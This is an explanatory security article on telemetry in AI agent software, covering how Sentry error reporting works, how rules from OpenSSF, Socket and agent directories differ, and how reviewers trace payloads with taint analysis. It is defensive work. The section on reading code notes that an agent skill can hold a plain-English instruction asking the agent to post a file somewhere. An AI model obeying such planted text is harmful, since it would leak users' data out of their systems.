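# Telemetry endpoints in AI agent software: telling error reporting from data exfiltration in static security review

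## What does agent software send home, and what can a reviewer see without running it?

Most modern programs send telemetry, which is data about their use or performance that they send automatically to their maker or to a service the maker has chosen. Error reporting is the part of telemetry that sends details of a crash or fault, such as the error message and the stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the fault occurred).

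Software for AI agents does this too, which makes work for security reviewers. Suppose a company wants to install an add-on for its coding agent. A scanner checks the add-on's files and flags a call to Sentry, a commercial service that collects error reports for software makers. The reviewer must decide whether the call is ordinary error reporting or exfiltration, which means sending data out of a system without the data owner's permission. The two look broadly alike because in both cases the program gathers data and posts it to a host on the internet.

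An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands or fetches web pages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Two common add-ons are agent skills and MCP servers. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. Agents, skills and MCP servers can all contain error-reporting code.

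### From exception to report

Sentry documents its client libraries in public, step by step, so they make a good example of how error reporting works.

1. The program starts the client library, usually in one line near the top of its code, and gives it a DSN (Data Source Name), the address and public key that tell a Sentry client which project receives its reports.
2. The library hooks into the program's error handling. When an operation fails and raises an exception, the library catches the exception together with its stack trace.
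3. The library builds an event, a structured record of the fault. According to Sentry's *Event Data*, the client adds context from the running program to the bare error, and Sentry encourages developers to attach more of their own.
4. The developer may filter the event. Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel* describes a function called `beforeSend`, which runs on each error event before it leaves and can strip values from the event or cancel it altogether.
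5. The library posts the event. It packs the event into an "envelope" and sends this to the path `/api/{PROJECT_ID}/envelope/` on the host that the DSN names, as Sentry's *Event Payloads* specifies.

The DSN is the first thing to read. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* gives its form as `{PROTOCOL}://{PUBLIC_KEY}:{SECRET_KEY}@{HOST}{PATH}/{PROJECT_ID}`. Sentry has effectively retired the secret key, so a current DSN normally has only the public key before the @ sign. In Sentry's example, the public key is `public`, the host is `sentry.example.com` and the project ID is 1, so the client would post events to `/api/1/envelope/` on that host. The library assembles that full address, so it doesn't appear in the program's own code.

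Anthropic lists `o1158394.ingest.us.sentry.io` among the hosts that one of its apps contacts, and says that blocking it affects only error reporting. The digits after the "o" are an organisation number, which matters because many unrelated Sentry customers share the rest of the hostname.

A DSN visible in source code is a false alarm, although an exposed key is normally a finding in its own right. Sentry considers DSNs safe to publish because they allow someone to submit new events but not to read any data. It does warn that anyone who has the DSN can abuse it by sending fake events to the project.

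Software with no DSN in its code may still send reports to Sentry. If the code supplies none, the client looks for an environment variable called `SENTRY_DSN`, and if the DSN is empty, it sends nothing. The same add-on can therefore send reports from one machine and not from another, depending on a value outside the package under review. Sentry also advises makers who ship software to customers' devices to provide a way to change the DSN without a new download. A program that fetches its reporting address at run time deserves a closer look, but it may only be following this advice.

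### The contents of an event

Sentry requires only an identifier, a timestamp and a platform name in each event. The optional fields hold what a developer needs to fix the fault, and sometimes much more. The table combines the definitions in *Event Payloads* with the longer field list that Sentry publishes for its client in the Elixir programming language.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `exception` | Type and message of the error, with the stack trace |
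| `breadcrumbs` | A trail of what the program did before the error |
| `request` | The web request in progress, if there was one |
| `user` | Identity of the person affected |
| `server_name` | The machine on which the error occurred |
| `release`, `environment` | Version of the program; production or test |
| `modules` | Installed libraries and their versions |
| `tags` | Short labels, each under 200 characters |
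| `extra` | Any further data the developer chooses to attach |
| `attachments` | Files that travel with the event |

A reviewer can check `release` and `modules` quickly, but `extra` and `attachments` deserve more time because they have no fixed meaning and accept whatever the developer puts there. Breadcrumbs can also be broad. In the client for React, a library for building web pages, they include everything the program writes to the browser's console, according to Sentry's *Data Collected for React*.

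The SonarQube CLI, a command-line tool from the code-analysis company SonarSource, sends a short crash report. SonarSource's *Telemetry and privacy* lists everything in it: the exception's type and message, the stack trace, the tool's version and the operating system. The tool removes the user's home directory path from the stack trace before sending the report. SonarSource states that neither its crash reports nor its usage telemetry includes source code, file contents or secrets.

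That is about as little as a crash report can hold and still be useful, but one item on the list, the exception message, is free text. Whether it stays free of secrets depends on what the tool's programmers and the developers of its libraries put into their error messages. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the tool scrubs the home directory, but confirming that no message ever contains a sensitive value is a much larger job.

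### Claude Code's three flows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several data flows. In late May 2026, around version 2.1.126, Anthropic's *Data usage* described three of them separately.

Claude Code sends Anthropic usage metrics covering latency, reliability and usage patterns. Anthropic states that these metrics include no code or file paths. Claude Code also sends error logs to Sentry. Anthropic gives the purpose of these logs ("operational error logging") and their encryption, but it doesn't list their fields, and its exclusion of code and file paths covers only the metrics. A reviewer has to examine the program to learn what an error log contains.

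The third flow starts when a user runs the `/feedback` command. Claude Code then sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Claude Code also sometimes shows a short satisfaction survey during a session. The survey itself records a rating, but a second question may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) and the raw session log. It first redacts known patterns of keys and tokens, but sends source code and file contents as they are.

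The largest payload in the product is sent by `/feedback`, which a user starts on purpose. A scanner that ranked the three flows by volume or sensitivity would put `/feedback` first and miss that the user's choice to send the data makes it acceptable. The other two flows, metrics and error logs, are on by default for people who connect directly to Anthropic's own interface, and each has its own off switch. Both were off by default in that version for people who reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex or Microsoft Foundry, with an exception for metrics when a host platform manages the connection.

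The services and command names behind these flows change, so a reviewer needs documentation that matches the version of the software. In an older text, Anthropic named Statsig, an outside analytics service, as the receiver of the metrics and called the feedback command `/bug`. By early December 2026, around version 2.1.328, Anthropic listed two hosts belonging to Datadog, a monitoring company, as carrying optional operational telemetry. A reviewer who compared the December program with the May description would find calls to Datadog missing from the description and might report them as undocumented.

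### Why agents raise the stakes

An agent's crash report can expose far more than a text editor's, which might reveal a file name. The process that reports an agent's errors can also handle the user's prompts, the project's source code, tool output and credentials for outside services. For example, if an MCP server fails to parse a configuration file and quotes the offending line in its error message, any password on that line is sent with the crash report, even though nobody intended any harm.

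Sentry's built-in filter catches some of this. The client replaces a value with "[Filtered]" when its field name looks sensitive, for instance when the name contains "token" or "password". Sentry's *Migrate from 10.x to 11.x for Browser JavaScript* calls the filter best effort because it matches on field names, so a credential in a field with some other name still gets through. The filter can also miss a password in the middle of an error message, because the password has no field name of its own.

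The data that software sends by default matters more than what it sends by accident. Sentry's *Data Collected for Node.js* covers the client for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. By default, this client sends the lines of code around each step of the stack trace. Those lines come from the program that failed, so in an add-on they are mostly the maker's own code, which the maker already has. If a developer uses the client's integrations for AI software, it also records system instructions, prompts, tool definitions, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the model's replies. If a developer connects an MCP server to Sentry's monitoring, the client records the arguments and results of that server's tools too. Sentry notes that this material may include tokens, file paths or private user content.

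Sentry's libraries can send this data even when nothing crashes, because they also measure performance. If the developer has turned that feature on, the libraries record model calls and tool calls as "spans", which are timing records for single operations. The current client sends spans in small batches as the operations finish. The `beforeSend` function does not process spans, which have a separate editing function, `beforeSendSpan`. A developer who has carefully filtered error events may therefore have no filter on any prompts recorded in spans.

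Version 11 of Sentry's JavaScript clients recently replaced a single privacy switch with a setting for each category of data, and the clients now collect more by default than before.

| Data | Default in version 10 | Default in version 11 |
|---|---|---|
| User information such as IP address | Not sent | Sent |
| Cookies | Not sent | Sent, with sensitive names filtered |
| Bodies of web requests | Size only | Sent, truncated |
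| Inputs and outputs of language models | Not sent | Sent |
| Data inside database queries | Not sent | Sent |
| Lines of code around each stack frame | 7 | 5 |

Two add-ons can therefore contain the same line of start-up code but send very different payloads, because their dependency lists specify different versions of Sentry's library. A developer who upgraded without reading the release notes would begin collecting users' prompts, even though they had written no code to do so. Sentry disclosed the change and published the settings that restore the old behaviour, but a reviewer can't assume that every add-on developer applied them.

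Agent makers also decide for themselves what their telemetry collects. The coding agent Cline keeps code, file contents and prompts out of its telemetry, with one exception. When a user sends requests to Cline's own model services, the telemetry for those requests can include the prompt and the response. It does not record them if the user chooses another model provider.

### Reading the code

Static review means judging software by reading or analysing its code, configuration and instructions without running it. Its basic tool is data-flow analysis, which the reviewer uses to establish whether a path connects a source, where the program reads sensitive data, to a sink, where data leaves the program. If an add-on reads an API key from an environment variable, copies it into the `extra` field of an event and passes the event to Sentry's client, the environment variable is the source and the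 call to the client is the sink.

It helps to distinguish the endpoint (the host and path to which a program sends data) from the payload (the data a request carries), because one host can receive anything from a site name to a whole conversation. According to Anthropic's guidance for the Claude Desktop app, Claude Code sends usage telemetry, without prompts or responses, to `api.anthropic.com`. The same host receives prompts when a customer uses Anthropic's interface directly. It also receives a safety check that Claude Code makes before fetching a web page, which Anthropic states carries only the site's name.

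A reviewer can usually learn from the code where the program sends data, which fields it fills and under what conditions it sends them. However, the destination may come from an environment variable. If some fields come from a library's defaults, the reviewer has to read the library at the exact version that the add-on installs. Data may also pass through the disk between source and sink. SonarSource's tool, for example, writes its usage events to a local file and sends them later, so the code that gathers the data and the code that sends it need not call each other. In an agent skill, the sink may be a plain English sentence that asks the agent to post a file somewhere. This has the same effect as a network call, so static review has to cover the instructions as well as the scripts.

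A reviewer cannot tell from the code what happens to data after it arrives. Sentry's *Scrubbing Sensitive Data* describes filters that a customer sets in Sentry's web interface and that apply immediately to new events. These filters keep sensitive values out of storage, but they are not visible in the add-on, and the customer can change them without changing the software. The code also does not show who in the receiving organisation reads the events or how long they are kept. Anthropic's stated policy is to keep `/feedback` transcripts for five years, which a reviewer cannot confirm or refute by reading Claude Code.

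## When does telemetry count as exfiltration?

A reviewer who knows what a program sends and where still needs a rule for deciding whether that is acceptable. No single body sets that rule. Organisations that keep malware databases, sell scanners, catalogue attacks or run add-on directories have each written rules for their own purposes, and those rules sometimes conflict on the same code.

A hypothetical add-on makes the rules easier to compare. When someone installs it, a script sends the computer's hostname, the user's login name and the add-on's version to a server on the maker's own domain. According to a comment in the script, the purpose is to count installs. This reporting is undocumented, and users can't turn it off.

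### Malware databases, scanners and attack catalogues

OpenSSF (2023), the Open Source Security Foundation, keeps a public database of malicious packages from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Its definition of a malicious package has three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The package is publicly available in a registry.
2. Either installing or using it would call for some sort of incident response, because of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or it exfiltrates an identifier that an attacker could use directly against the victim.
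3. Either it violates the registry's terms, or people would reasonably consider that the registry has to remove it.

The example of such an identifier is a username, which helps an attacker with phishing or with guessing passwords.

According to OpenSSF, telemetry "on its own, is not malicious", and many open-source packages use it to track installs, behaviour and performance. It can count as malicious if someone abuses it "to exfiltrate and steal sensitive data, or provide remote access".

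The invented add-on falls between the definition and the clause. It sends a username, which OpenSSF lists as a dangerous identifier, but only to count installs, which OpenSSF lists as ordinary telemetry. Saying that the add-on "exfiltrates" the username doesn't settle the matter, because the word applies only if the sender lacks permission. Careful reviewers could still disagree about whether the registry should remove the package.

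OSV's *MAL-2024-9409* (2024), an entry in a public database that shares OpenSSF's reports, concerns a PyPI package that only reported basic data such as the hostname and the current working directory. The entry puts the package in a category for probable security tests "with clearly low-harm possibilities" but still lists it as malicious, for two reasons. The package contacted a domain associated with malicious activity, and it used dependency confusion, which means publishing a public package under the name of a company's private one so that the company's tools install the wrong package. OpenSSF treats every dependency confusion package as malicious, even an empty one, because it has the same effect as an attacker replacing the company's code. The listing therefore depended more on how the package reached its victims and which host it contacted than on what data it sent.

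A commercial scanner has to deal with telemetry that nobody considers malicious. Socket's *Telemetry* describes an alert that Socket, a company that scans open-source packages, reserves for code that reports on its own use. The company rates the alert high and gives three reasons:

- **Privacy:** the data may include sensitive information about the user or the system.
- **Data security:** someone may intercept the data on the way or get at it in insecure storage.
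- **Compliance:** collection has to follow privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR.

These reasons apply even if the maker doesn't intend to steal data. Socket advises customers to find out what telemetry the package collects, then limit it or turn it off.

By contrast, Socket's *Known malware* defines malware as software "specifically designed to cause harm", rates it critical and recommends removal. A package gets the label if a researcher confirms the threat, if it contains files that researchers have already confirmed as malicious, or if another security database lists it. Socket's *Alert Categories* describes a critical package as unsuitable for most applications and a high-rated one as unsafe until someone has inspected it by hand. A telemetry alert, which is rated high, therefore means that someone should review the package.

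Socket's *Supply Chain Risk* rates telemetry as severely as obfuscated code and malware that an AI scanner suspects but nobody has confirmed. It rates plain network access only medium. The shared rating can mislead a team that sorts findings by severity alone, because a documented usage counter will appear next to suspected malware.

The invented add-on would probably trigger a telemetry alert and a second high-rated alert for its install script. It would get the malware label only if a researcher confirmed a threat or another database listed it. Because Socket accepts other databases' listings, an OpenSSF decision to list the add-on could move it from "inspect" to "remove" without any new evidence about the code.

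MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams use to label what they find. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) covers attackers who send stolen data through an existing, legitimate service, such as Google Drive or Telegram, instead of their own control channel. The traffic blends in because machines on the network often use the service already, and firewalls may let it through. This is relevant to telemetry review because commercial error-reporting services are also legitimate and contacted by many machines. However, MITRE assumes that an adversary is at work and gives no test for telling an adversary from the software's maker. The category doesn't fit the invented add-on, which uses its maker's own server. If the add-on posted to Sentry instead, a reviewer would have to decide that the report was theft before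 applying the label.

### What directories and marketplaces demand

A directory can refuse an add-on without proving that anyone meant harm, so its rules can be stricter than a malware database's.

Anthropic's Software Directory Policy covers the MCP servers, skills and plugins that Anthropic lists for Claude. Software may collect only the data from the user's context that it needs to function, and it may not collect extraneous conversation data, "even for logging purposes". Developers whose software collects user data or connects to a remote service must publish a privacy policy explaining how they collect, use and retain data. They must also verify that they own or control every endpoint and domain the software connects to, although plugins may use any connector Anthropic has approved.

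Read literally, the ownership rule is hard to apply to third-party error reporting, because Sentry owns the host that receives the reports, though a maker could argue that it controls its own Sentry project. Anthropic asks developers who submit plugins whether the plugin sends data to services other than its declared connectors, and a plugin can fail the security scan because it "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". The question and the word "undisclosed" suggest that Anthropic may accept an outside service if the developer declares it.

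OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set similar limits for the directory that serves ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Plugins may gather only the minimum data their function requires, and they may not collect passwords, API keys or other credentials. OpenAI allows tracking through metadata, such as timestamps and IP addresses, only if the developer discloses it explicitly, keeps it narrow and gives users meaningful control.

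Older guidance, written specifically for telemetry, covers extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft's *Telemetry extension authors guide* requires an extension to check whether the user has enabled telemetry in the editor and to send nothing if not, even when the extension's own setting is on. Authors should collect as little as possible, be open about it and leave out personally identifiable information. Any collection system they build themselves should ask for consent. The editor does not enforce all of these rules. Microsoft's *Manage telemetry in enterprise environments* warns administrators that some third-party extensions might not respect the editor's setting, so a reviewer has to look for the check in each extension's code.

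The invented add-on would fail in all three places. Counting installs doesn't require a login name, which is also personal information on most readings. The maker has published no privacy policy, disclosed nothing and offered users no control. The add-on satisfies only Anthropic's ownership rule, because the maker runs the server.

### Where the rules disagree

Suppose the maker replaces the login name and hostname with a random number, documents the report and respects the user's telemetry setting. There would then be no case for listing the add-on as malicious under OpenSSF's definition, and it would largely comply with Microsoft's guidance. Socket may well keep its high-rated alert, because the package would still contain telemetry.

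The agent directories are harder to satisfy, because Anthropic and OpenAI both measure necessity against the add-on's function. An add-on can format spreadsheets without reporting its version, so a strict reader could reject even the repaired report, along with almost all other error reporting. OpenAI's separate allowance for disclosed, controllable metadata suggests that it doesn't intend that result. Microsoft tells authors not to collect more telemetry than necessary, which accepts some telemetry as legitimate and limits it to what the author needs.

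The directories also differ over outside services. Microsoft recommends a telemetry module that sends reports to Application Insights, a monitoring service that Microsoft runs and extension authors use. An add-on that likewise sends reports to a service its author doesn't run could violate Anthropic's ownership rule. A reviewer who writes "violates marketplace policy" in a finding therefore has to name the marketplace.

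### Three verdicts and four questions

These organisations each classify telemetry somewhat differently, but their rules together support three verdicts. Expected reporting goes to an identifiable maker or a service the maker chose, stays within its purpose and matches what users were told. Excessive collection is reporting by an identifiable maker that takes more data than its stated purpose needs or more than users were told. Covert exfiltration is exfiltration that the sender hides or misrepresents.

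Four questions sort a given piece of code. The table shows typical answers.

| Question | Expected reporting | Excessive collection | Covert exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data? | The maker, or a service it chose | The maker, or a service it chose | Often a party the user can't identify, or one posing as someone else |
| What does the program send? | Versions, error types, counts | Also names, file contents or prompts | Often credentials, private files or identity data |
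| What did the maker tell users, and can they refuse? | An accurate account, with a way to refuse | Too little, or no way to refuse | Nothing, or something false |
| Does the stated purpose need the data? | Yes | Only some of it | No, or the purpose is a pretext |

The fourth question uses the purpose of the report, as Microsoft does, and not the add-on's function.

The answers won't always all fall in one column. Expected reporting differs from excessive collection mostly in what the program sends and whether the purpose needs it. Excessive collection becomes covert exfiltration when it is concealed. If a known maker's add-on secretly copied API keys into crash reports, that would still be covert exfiltration, even though everyone knew who received them.

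By this test, the invented add-on's report is excessive collection. The maker is identifiable and the purpose is believable, but that purpose requires only the version, and at most a random number as well to avoid counting one machine twice. Users aren't told about the report and can't refuse it. This is better classed as carelessness about privacy than as concealment, although one could argue that not telling users is concealment. The script is plainly written and contains an honest comment and the maker's own domain, so it hides nothing from a reviewer. Sending the same three values to an unexplained host, or disguising the code that sends them, would change the verdict.

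### The dispute over intent

Some definitions of malware depend on the author's intent. Socket's definition includes the phrase "specifically designed", and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent skill as malicious only if its code also indicates intentional abuse. OpenSSF's three conditions don't mention intent, although the words "abused" and "steal" in its telemetry clause come close.

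Reviewers have good reason to distinguish accidental leaks from deliberate theft. A user whose password leaks in a crash report has to change it either way, but if harm alone made software malicious, every developer with such a bug would be classed as an attacker. OpenSSF avoids this by keeping vulnerability reports out of its database of malicious packages. The distinction also affects what the reviewer does next, because an honest developer will usually fix a leak once someone reports it.

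The same code can serve either motive. In 2025, three npm packages with names such as "cursor-retrieval" targeted Cursor, an AI code editor. Socket found that they collected sensitive environment variables and sent them to the publisher's servers. The publisher had used an email address at Snyk, a security company. SecurityWeek's *Snyk Says 'Malicious' NPM Packages Part of Research Project* reports that the company suggested nobody was at risk. Slashdot's *Snyk Researcher Caught Deploying Malicious Code Targeting AI Startup* reports that OpenSSF's scanner flagged all three as malicious. That fits OpenSSF's rules, which explicitly cover security researchers' activity. Even if Snyk's account is right, anyone who installed a package sent their environment variables to a stranger and could not determine the stranger's motives from the code.

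A case from June 2026 is closer to the invented add-on. OSV's *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* (2026) describes a package whose install script sent the user's hostname, username, GitHub login, email addresses from Git and SSH files, and cloud account names. The script deliberately skipped lines that held credentials. Amazon Inspector, the scanning service that reported the package, described the data as valuable for targeted phishing.

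OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* (2026) traced this package and several similar ones to an account tied to the founder of a security startup. The analysts rejected legitimate research as an explanation and thought the founder might be building a commercial dataset, but acknowledged that static analysis couldn't verify any motive.

The package posed as part of OpenAI's developer tools and sent its data to a host with no documented link to the publisher. Comments in the script described the data as "anonymous diagnostics", but the payload identified the user and up to fifteen people who had committed code from the same machine. A reviewer can establish these facts from the files and the package's public listing, and they justify a finding of covert exfiltration whatever the founder's motive.

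A finding that leaves out motive should still include the details of the payload. The OSV record also includes a GitHub advisory to treat any computer with the package as fully compromised and replace every secret on it. That is a cautious response to malware in general, but the script that Amazon Inspector described took no credentials. The people whose names and addresses it sent are more likely to need a warning about phishing, which the advisory doesn't include.

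## How does a reviewer trace what a telemetry call sends?

A verdict on telemetry depends on what a program sends, where it sends it and what sets it off. A reviewer can establish most of this from the code in six steps:

1. List every sink, including those inside libraries.
2. Work out where each sink sends its data.
3. Trace each field of the payload back to its source.
4. Look for filters, and check that they actually run.
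5. Find the condition that switches sending on.
6. Find what triggers a report, and how often.

It's worth keeping to this order, because a sink with no working destination needs no further tracing.

### Sinks and destinations

Searching only an add-on's own files for network calls misses the sinks in its libraries. screenpipe's *sdk-v0.4.3* release note describes a library that developers build into their own apps. Unless the developer turns telemetry off, the library sends crash reports to Sentry and usage events to PostHog, an analytics service. An app that includes the library therefore has two telemetry sinks, even if its own developers wrote no telemetry code.

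An ordinary-looking function can also lead to a sink. XcodeBuildMCP is an MCP server that lets agents use Xcode, Apple's development tool. According to XcodeBuildMCP's *Investigation*, a privacy audit from early 2026, its logging function sent every error message to Sentry by default, including messages about failures in the user's own project.

Newer software may send telemetry without an explicit call in its code. From version 11.1.0, Sentry's JavaScript client monitors most MCP servers automatically, so a developer no longer has to wrap the server in a monitoring function. On servers, the client also adds tracing headers to all outgoing web requests by default, so hosts unrelated to Sentry receive a little of its data.

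A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and count a sink that sends nothing. Agora documented a release of its command-line tool in which telemetry was on by default but the program didn't yet include Sentry's client, so every telemetry call did nothing. Agora planned to add the client in the next release, so a reviewer who cleared the tool would have had to check it again after the update.

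A Sentry client normally sends events to the destination given in its DSN. Sentry's *Options for Bun*, which covers the client for one JavaScript runtime, describes a `tunnel` option that sends them to a URL the developer supplies instead, usually to get past ad blockers or control the events more closely. The DSN must still be in the code, so a reviewer who checked only the DSN would name the wrong host when `tunnel` is set. A developer can also replace the `transport`, the part of the client that sends events.

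Some addresses aren't in the source code. rtk's *privacy* (2026) concerns a command-line tool that sends a ping to a URL its maker sets at compile time. If the maker compiles it without a URL, it sends nothing. A reviewer can see the ping in the source but has to get the address from the released program.

### Fields and filters

The reviewer traces back the value of each field the developer sets, through assignments and function calls, to where the program first obtained it. The other fields get their values from the library's defaults.

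Reviewers can easily miss two of Sentry's defaults. The client sends a server name, which is the machine's hostname unless the developer changes it. Sentry also lists local variable values from the stack trace among the data it collects by default. A crash report may therefore contain whatever the failing function was working on, such as the text of a file, even though the add-on's developer never chose to send it. The client cuts off data nested below three levels, which limits the volume but doesn't remove a secret near the top.

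The reviewer then looks for filters. Sentry lets developers filter error events with `beforeSend`, spans with `beforeSendSpan`, and three other types of data with separate functions.

| Data | Function the developer can supply | Can it cancel the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Error events | `beforeSend` | Yes |
| Breadcrumbs | `beforeBreadcrumb` | Yes |
| Spans | `beforeSendSpan` | No |
| Logs | `beforeSendLog` | Yes |
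| Metrics | `beforeSendMetric` | Yes |

Sentry guarantees that `beforeSend` runs last, so it receives the final version of an event. Developers can add other processing functions, but these run in no fixed order, so one that removes sensitive values may run before another that adds some.

Code can also include a filter that doesn't work. Sentry ignores a `beforeSendSpan` function if its format doesn't match the way the client sends spans. Version 11 also moved the text that describes a span from the `description` field to `name`, so an older filter that blanks `description` may leave the text in place after an upgrade.

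Sentry's built-in filter allows partial matches and ignores case, so "auth" also catches `X-Auth-Token`, but the filter checks only field names. Privacy settings are also limited. According to Sentry, they control only what the client collects automatically, and anything the developer attaches manually is still sent. Even if an add-on turns off the collection of user information, the reviewer should search its code for `setUser`, which attaches a person's identity.

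### Switches and triggers

Most telemetry code checks a setting, an environment variable or the user's answer to a question before it sends anything. The reviewer should read every branch of that check, including those that run when the setting is missing or the check itself fails.

What the switch controls also matters. Sentry's `enabled` option stops events, but Sentry advises developers who want the client completely off not to start it. The forum thread *Electron Helper wants to connect to ingest.sentry.io* describes how the note-taking app Joplin tried to contact Sentry even though it didn't upload crash logs by default. The developer who had added the client guessed that starting it was enough to open a connection, and said he would disable that too.

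What triggers a telemetry call and how often it runs are evidence of its purpose. The rtk tool sends its ping every 23 hours, which is consistent with estimating how many copies are in use each day. The same ping every minute would need another explanation. With Sentry, the reviewer has to check both `sampleRate`, which sets the share of error events the client sends, and `tracesSampleRate`, which sets the share of traces (linked timing records for whole operations). An add-on that crashes once a month sends few error events, but it might produce a trace every time someone uses it.

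### Taint analysis

Taint analysis automates the slowest step, which is tracing fields back to their sources. The tool marks data from chosen sources as "tainted", follows it through the program, and reports any place where it reaches a sink. Consider this pseudocode:

```
host = "https://reports.example.com/events"

version = read_own_version()
post(host, {"version": version})

key = read_environment_variable("API_KEY")
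message = "start-up failed, key=" + key
post(host, {"message": message})
```

Suppose the rule treats `read_environment_variable` as a source and `post` as a sink. The tool marks `key` as tainted because it comes from the source, and then marks `message` because it contains `key`. It reports the call that sends `message` but not the one that sends `version`, which no tainted data reaches. A check of the destination alone would treat the two calls identically.

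Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what removes the taint. If the program sent only a hash of the key (a fixed-length code calculated from it), the receiver couldn't easily recover the key, and many rules would treat the value as clean. A "yes" or "no" indicating whether the key exists is harder to classify, because it depends on the key but contains no part of it, and most tools track copies of data rather than conclusions drawn from it.

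The theory behind taint tracking dates from the 1970s, when Dorothy Denning published a formal model of secure information flow. Programmers later used the technique mainly to stop untrusted input from reaching dangerous commands. Privacy researchers used it to follow private data out of a system, as William Enck and colleagues did on Android phones with TaintDroid (2010).

AppIntent (2013), by Zhemin Yang and colleagues, addressed a weakness of this approach. A tool that reports every flow of private data will flag a messaging app for sending the user's messages, which the app has to do. The researchers argued that it is better to ask whether the user intended the transmission. For each transmission, AppIntent worked out the sequence of taps and other screen actions that would lead to it and showed the sequence to an analyst, who judged whether the user intended it. The researchers tested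 the tool on 750 malicious apps and 1,000 popular free ones.

AppIntent's question is harder to apply to an AI agent. A user may ask the agent to fix a bug, and the agent may then choose twenty tool calls on its own, none of which corresponds to a specific tap or command by the user.

### GuardDog's rule

GuardDog, Datadog's open-source scanner for malicious packages, uses a taint rule to detect exfiltration of sensitive data. Datadog's *Finding malicious PyPI packages through static code analysis* (2022) includes a simplified version. The sources are the machine's hostname and two environment variables that hold keys for Amazon's cloud service. The sink is any call through `requests`, a popular Python library for web requests. If data from a source reaches the sink, the tool warns that the package is sending sensitive data to a remote server.

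A rule like this finds only what its author listed. The simplified version would miss the pseudocode above, even translated into Python, because `API_KEY` isn't one of the two variables it names. It would also miss a real cloud key sent through Sentry's client, because it covers only `requests`. The full rule covered more, including Amazon's credentials file. In GuardDog 2.0, Datadog extended the rule to sensitive databases because browsers store credentials in them.

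The warning is also stronger than the analysis can support. Datadog used GuardDog to find `bleurt`, a package that sent the hostname, username and working directory to a remote server during installation. Datadog's analysts didn't consider this actively malicious, though they thought it might be preparation for an attack. An add-on that sent the hostname to its own maker to count installs would trigger the same rule. The rule establishes that the data leaves the machine, but the reviewer still has to judge why it is sent and what users were told.

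GuardDog no longer works this way. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) describes the move from Semgrep, which did the taint tracking, to YARA, which looks for patterns in files. Semgrep was slow on large packages, and Datadog found that the old rules fitted known examples too closely. The new version has one set of rules for capabilities, such as making network calls, and another for signs of a threat, such as the names of sensitive environment variables. It combines the matches into a risk score from 0 to 10.

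That design is sensible for sorting thousands of packages, but it is less useful for telemetry. An add-on might read a cloud key to log in to the user's cloud account and separately report its own version number. It can match both sets of rules even though the report never contains the key. Only a trace from source to sink would distinguish this add-on from one that includes the key in its report.

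### The Task Master case

Task Master, also known as Claude Task Master, divides software projects into tasks for coding agents and runs from the command line or as an MCP server. It added Sentry in late 2025. Someone later challenged the set-up in issue #1681 of the project's public repository, quoting minified code from the package. A reviewer can check the issue's points one by one against the readable source code.

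The dispute is about four settings rather than the destination, which is easy to find. The DSN is in the code, and the release note that announced the change, *task-master-ai@0.37.0*, describes it as Task Master's internal telemetry address, which users can't configure.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sendDefaultPii` | `true` | Lets the client collect personally identifiable information, such as user identity |
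| `recordInputs` | `true` | Records the prompts that Task Master sends to a model |
| `recordOutputs` | `true` | Records the model's replies |
| `tracesSampleRate` | `1.0` | Sends every trace |

`tracesSampleRate` controls how many operations the client reports but doesn't affect what each report contains. At 0.1, Task Master would still send about a tenth of its users' prompts. When XcodeBuildMCP's developers fixed a similar setup, they left this rate at 1.0 and turned off the recording of inputs and outputs.

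Changing `sendDefaultPii` alone wouldn't stop Task Master from sending prompts to Sentry. Task Master reaches its models through the Vercel AI SDK, a library for calling language models. Since a change by AbhiPrasad (2025), `sendDefaultPii` has controlled whether Sentry's client records prompts sent through that library, unless the developer sets `recordInputs` and `recordOutputs`. Task Master sets both, once when it starts the client and again for individual model calls. Upgrading to version 11 of the client wouldn't help either, because that version drops `sendDefaultPii` and collects the same broad range of data by default.

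The `sendDefaultPii` setting does matter for the MCP server. According to Sentry's *Set Up MCP Servers*, it determines whether version 10 of the client records the arguments of tool calls, unless the developer chooses otherwise. XcodeBuildMCP's audit confirmed this in the client's code for both arguments and results. It also found that the built-in privacy filter for MCP removes only network details, such as the caller's address, and leaves the content of tool calls unchanged. Fully fixing Task Master would therefore require changing `sendDefaultPii` as well as the two recording settings.

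Task Master's developers may have copied these values from Sentry's own sample code for MCP servers, which has recorded inputs and outputs and used a trace rate of 1.0. The sample makes sense for a company monitoring its own server, but Task Master runs on other people's computers and handles their prompts.

#### Prompts with no visible send call

A reviewer who searched Task Master for code that posts prompts to Sentry wouldn't find any. The prompts leave in four steps:

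1. When Task Master starts, it starts Sentry's client and loads Sentry's integration for the Vercel AI SDK.
2. The user runs a command such as `parse-prd`, which turns a product requirements document into tasks. Task Master passes the prompt to the SDK, together with a small object that turns telemetry on.
3. The SDK calls the model and creates a span for the operation, which includes the prompt and the reply.
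4. Sentry's integration picks up the span, and the client posts it to the host in the DSN.

The only network call near the prompt is the one to the model. To find the telemetry flow, a reviewer has to look for the start-up code and the telemetry object. A taint tool likewise needs a rule that treats the SDK's functions as sinks whenever recording is on.

The start-up code contains neither `beforeSend` nor `beforeSendSpan`, so nothing in it removes secrets from a prompt. Sentry's servers offer some protection, but in 2025 *Data Privacy* warned that Sentry's standard scrubbing didn't cover AI content by default. The current version lists what Sentry removes from prompts and replies if the customer has the default filters on. The list includes email addresses, credit card numbers, IBAN bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a common form of login credential), but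 not passwords.

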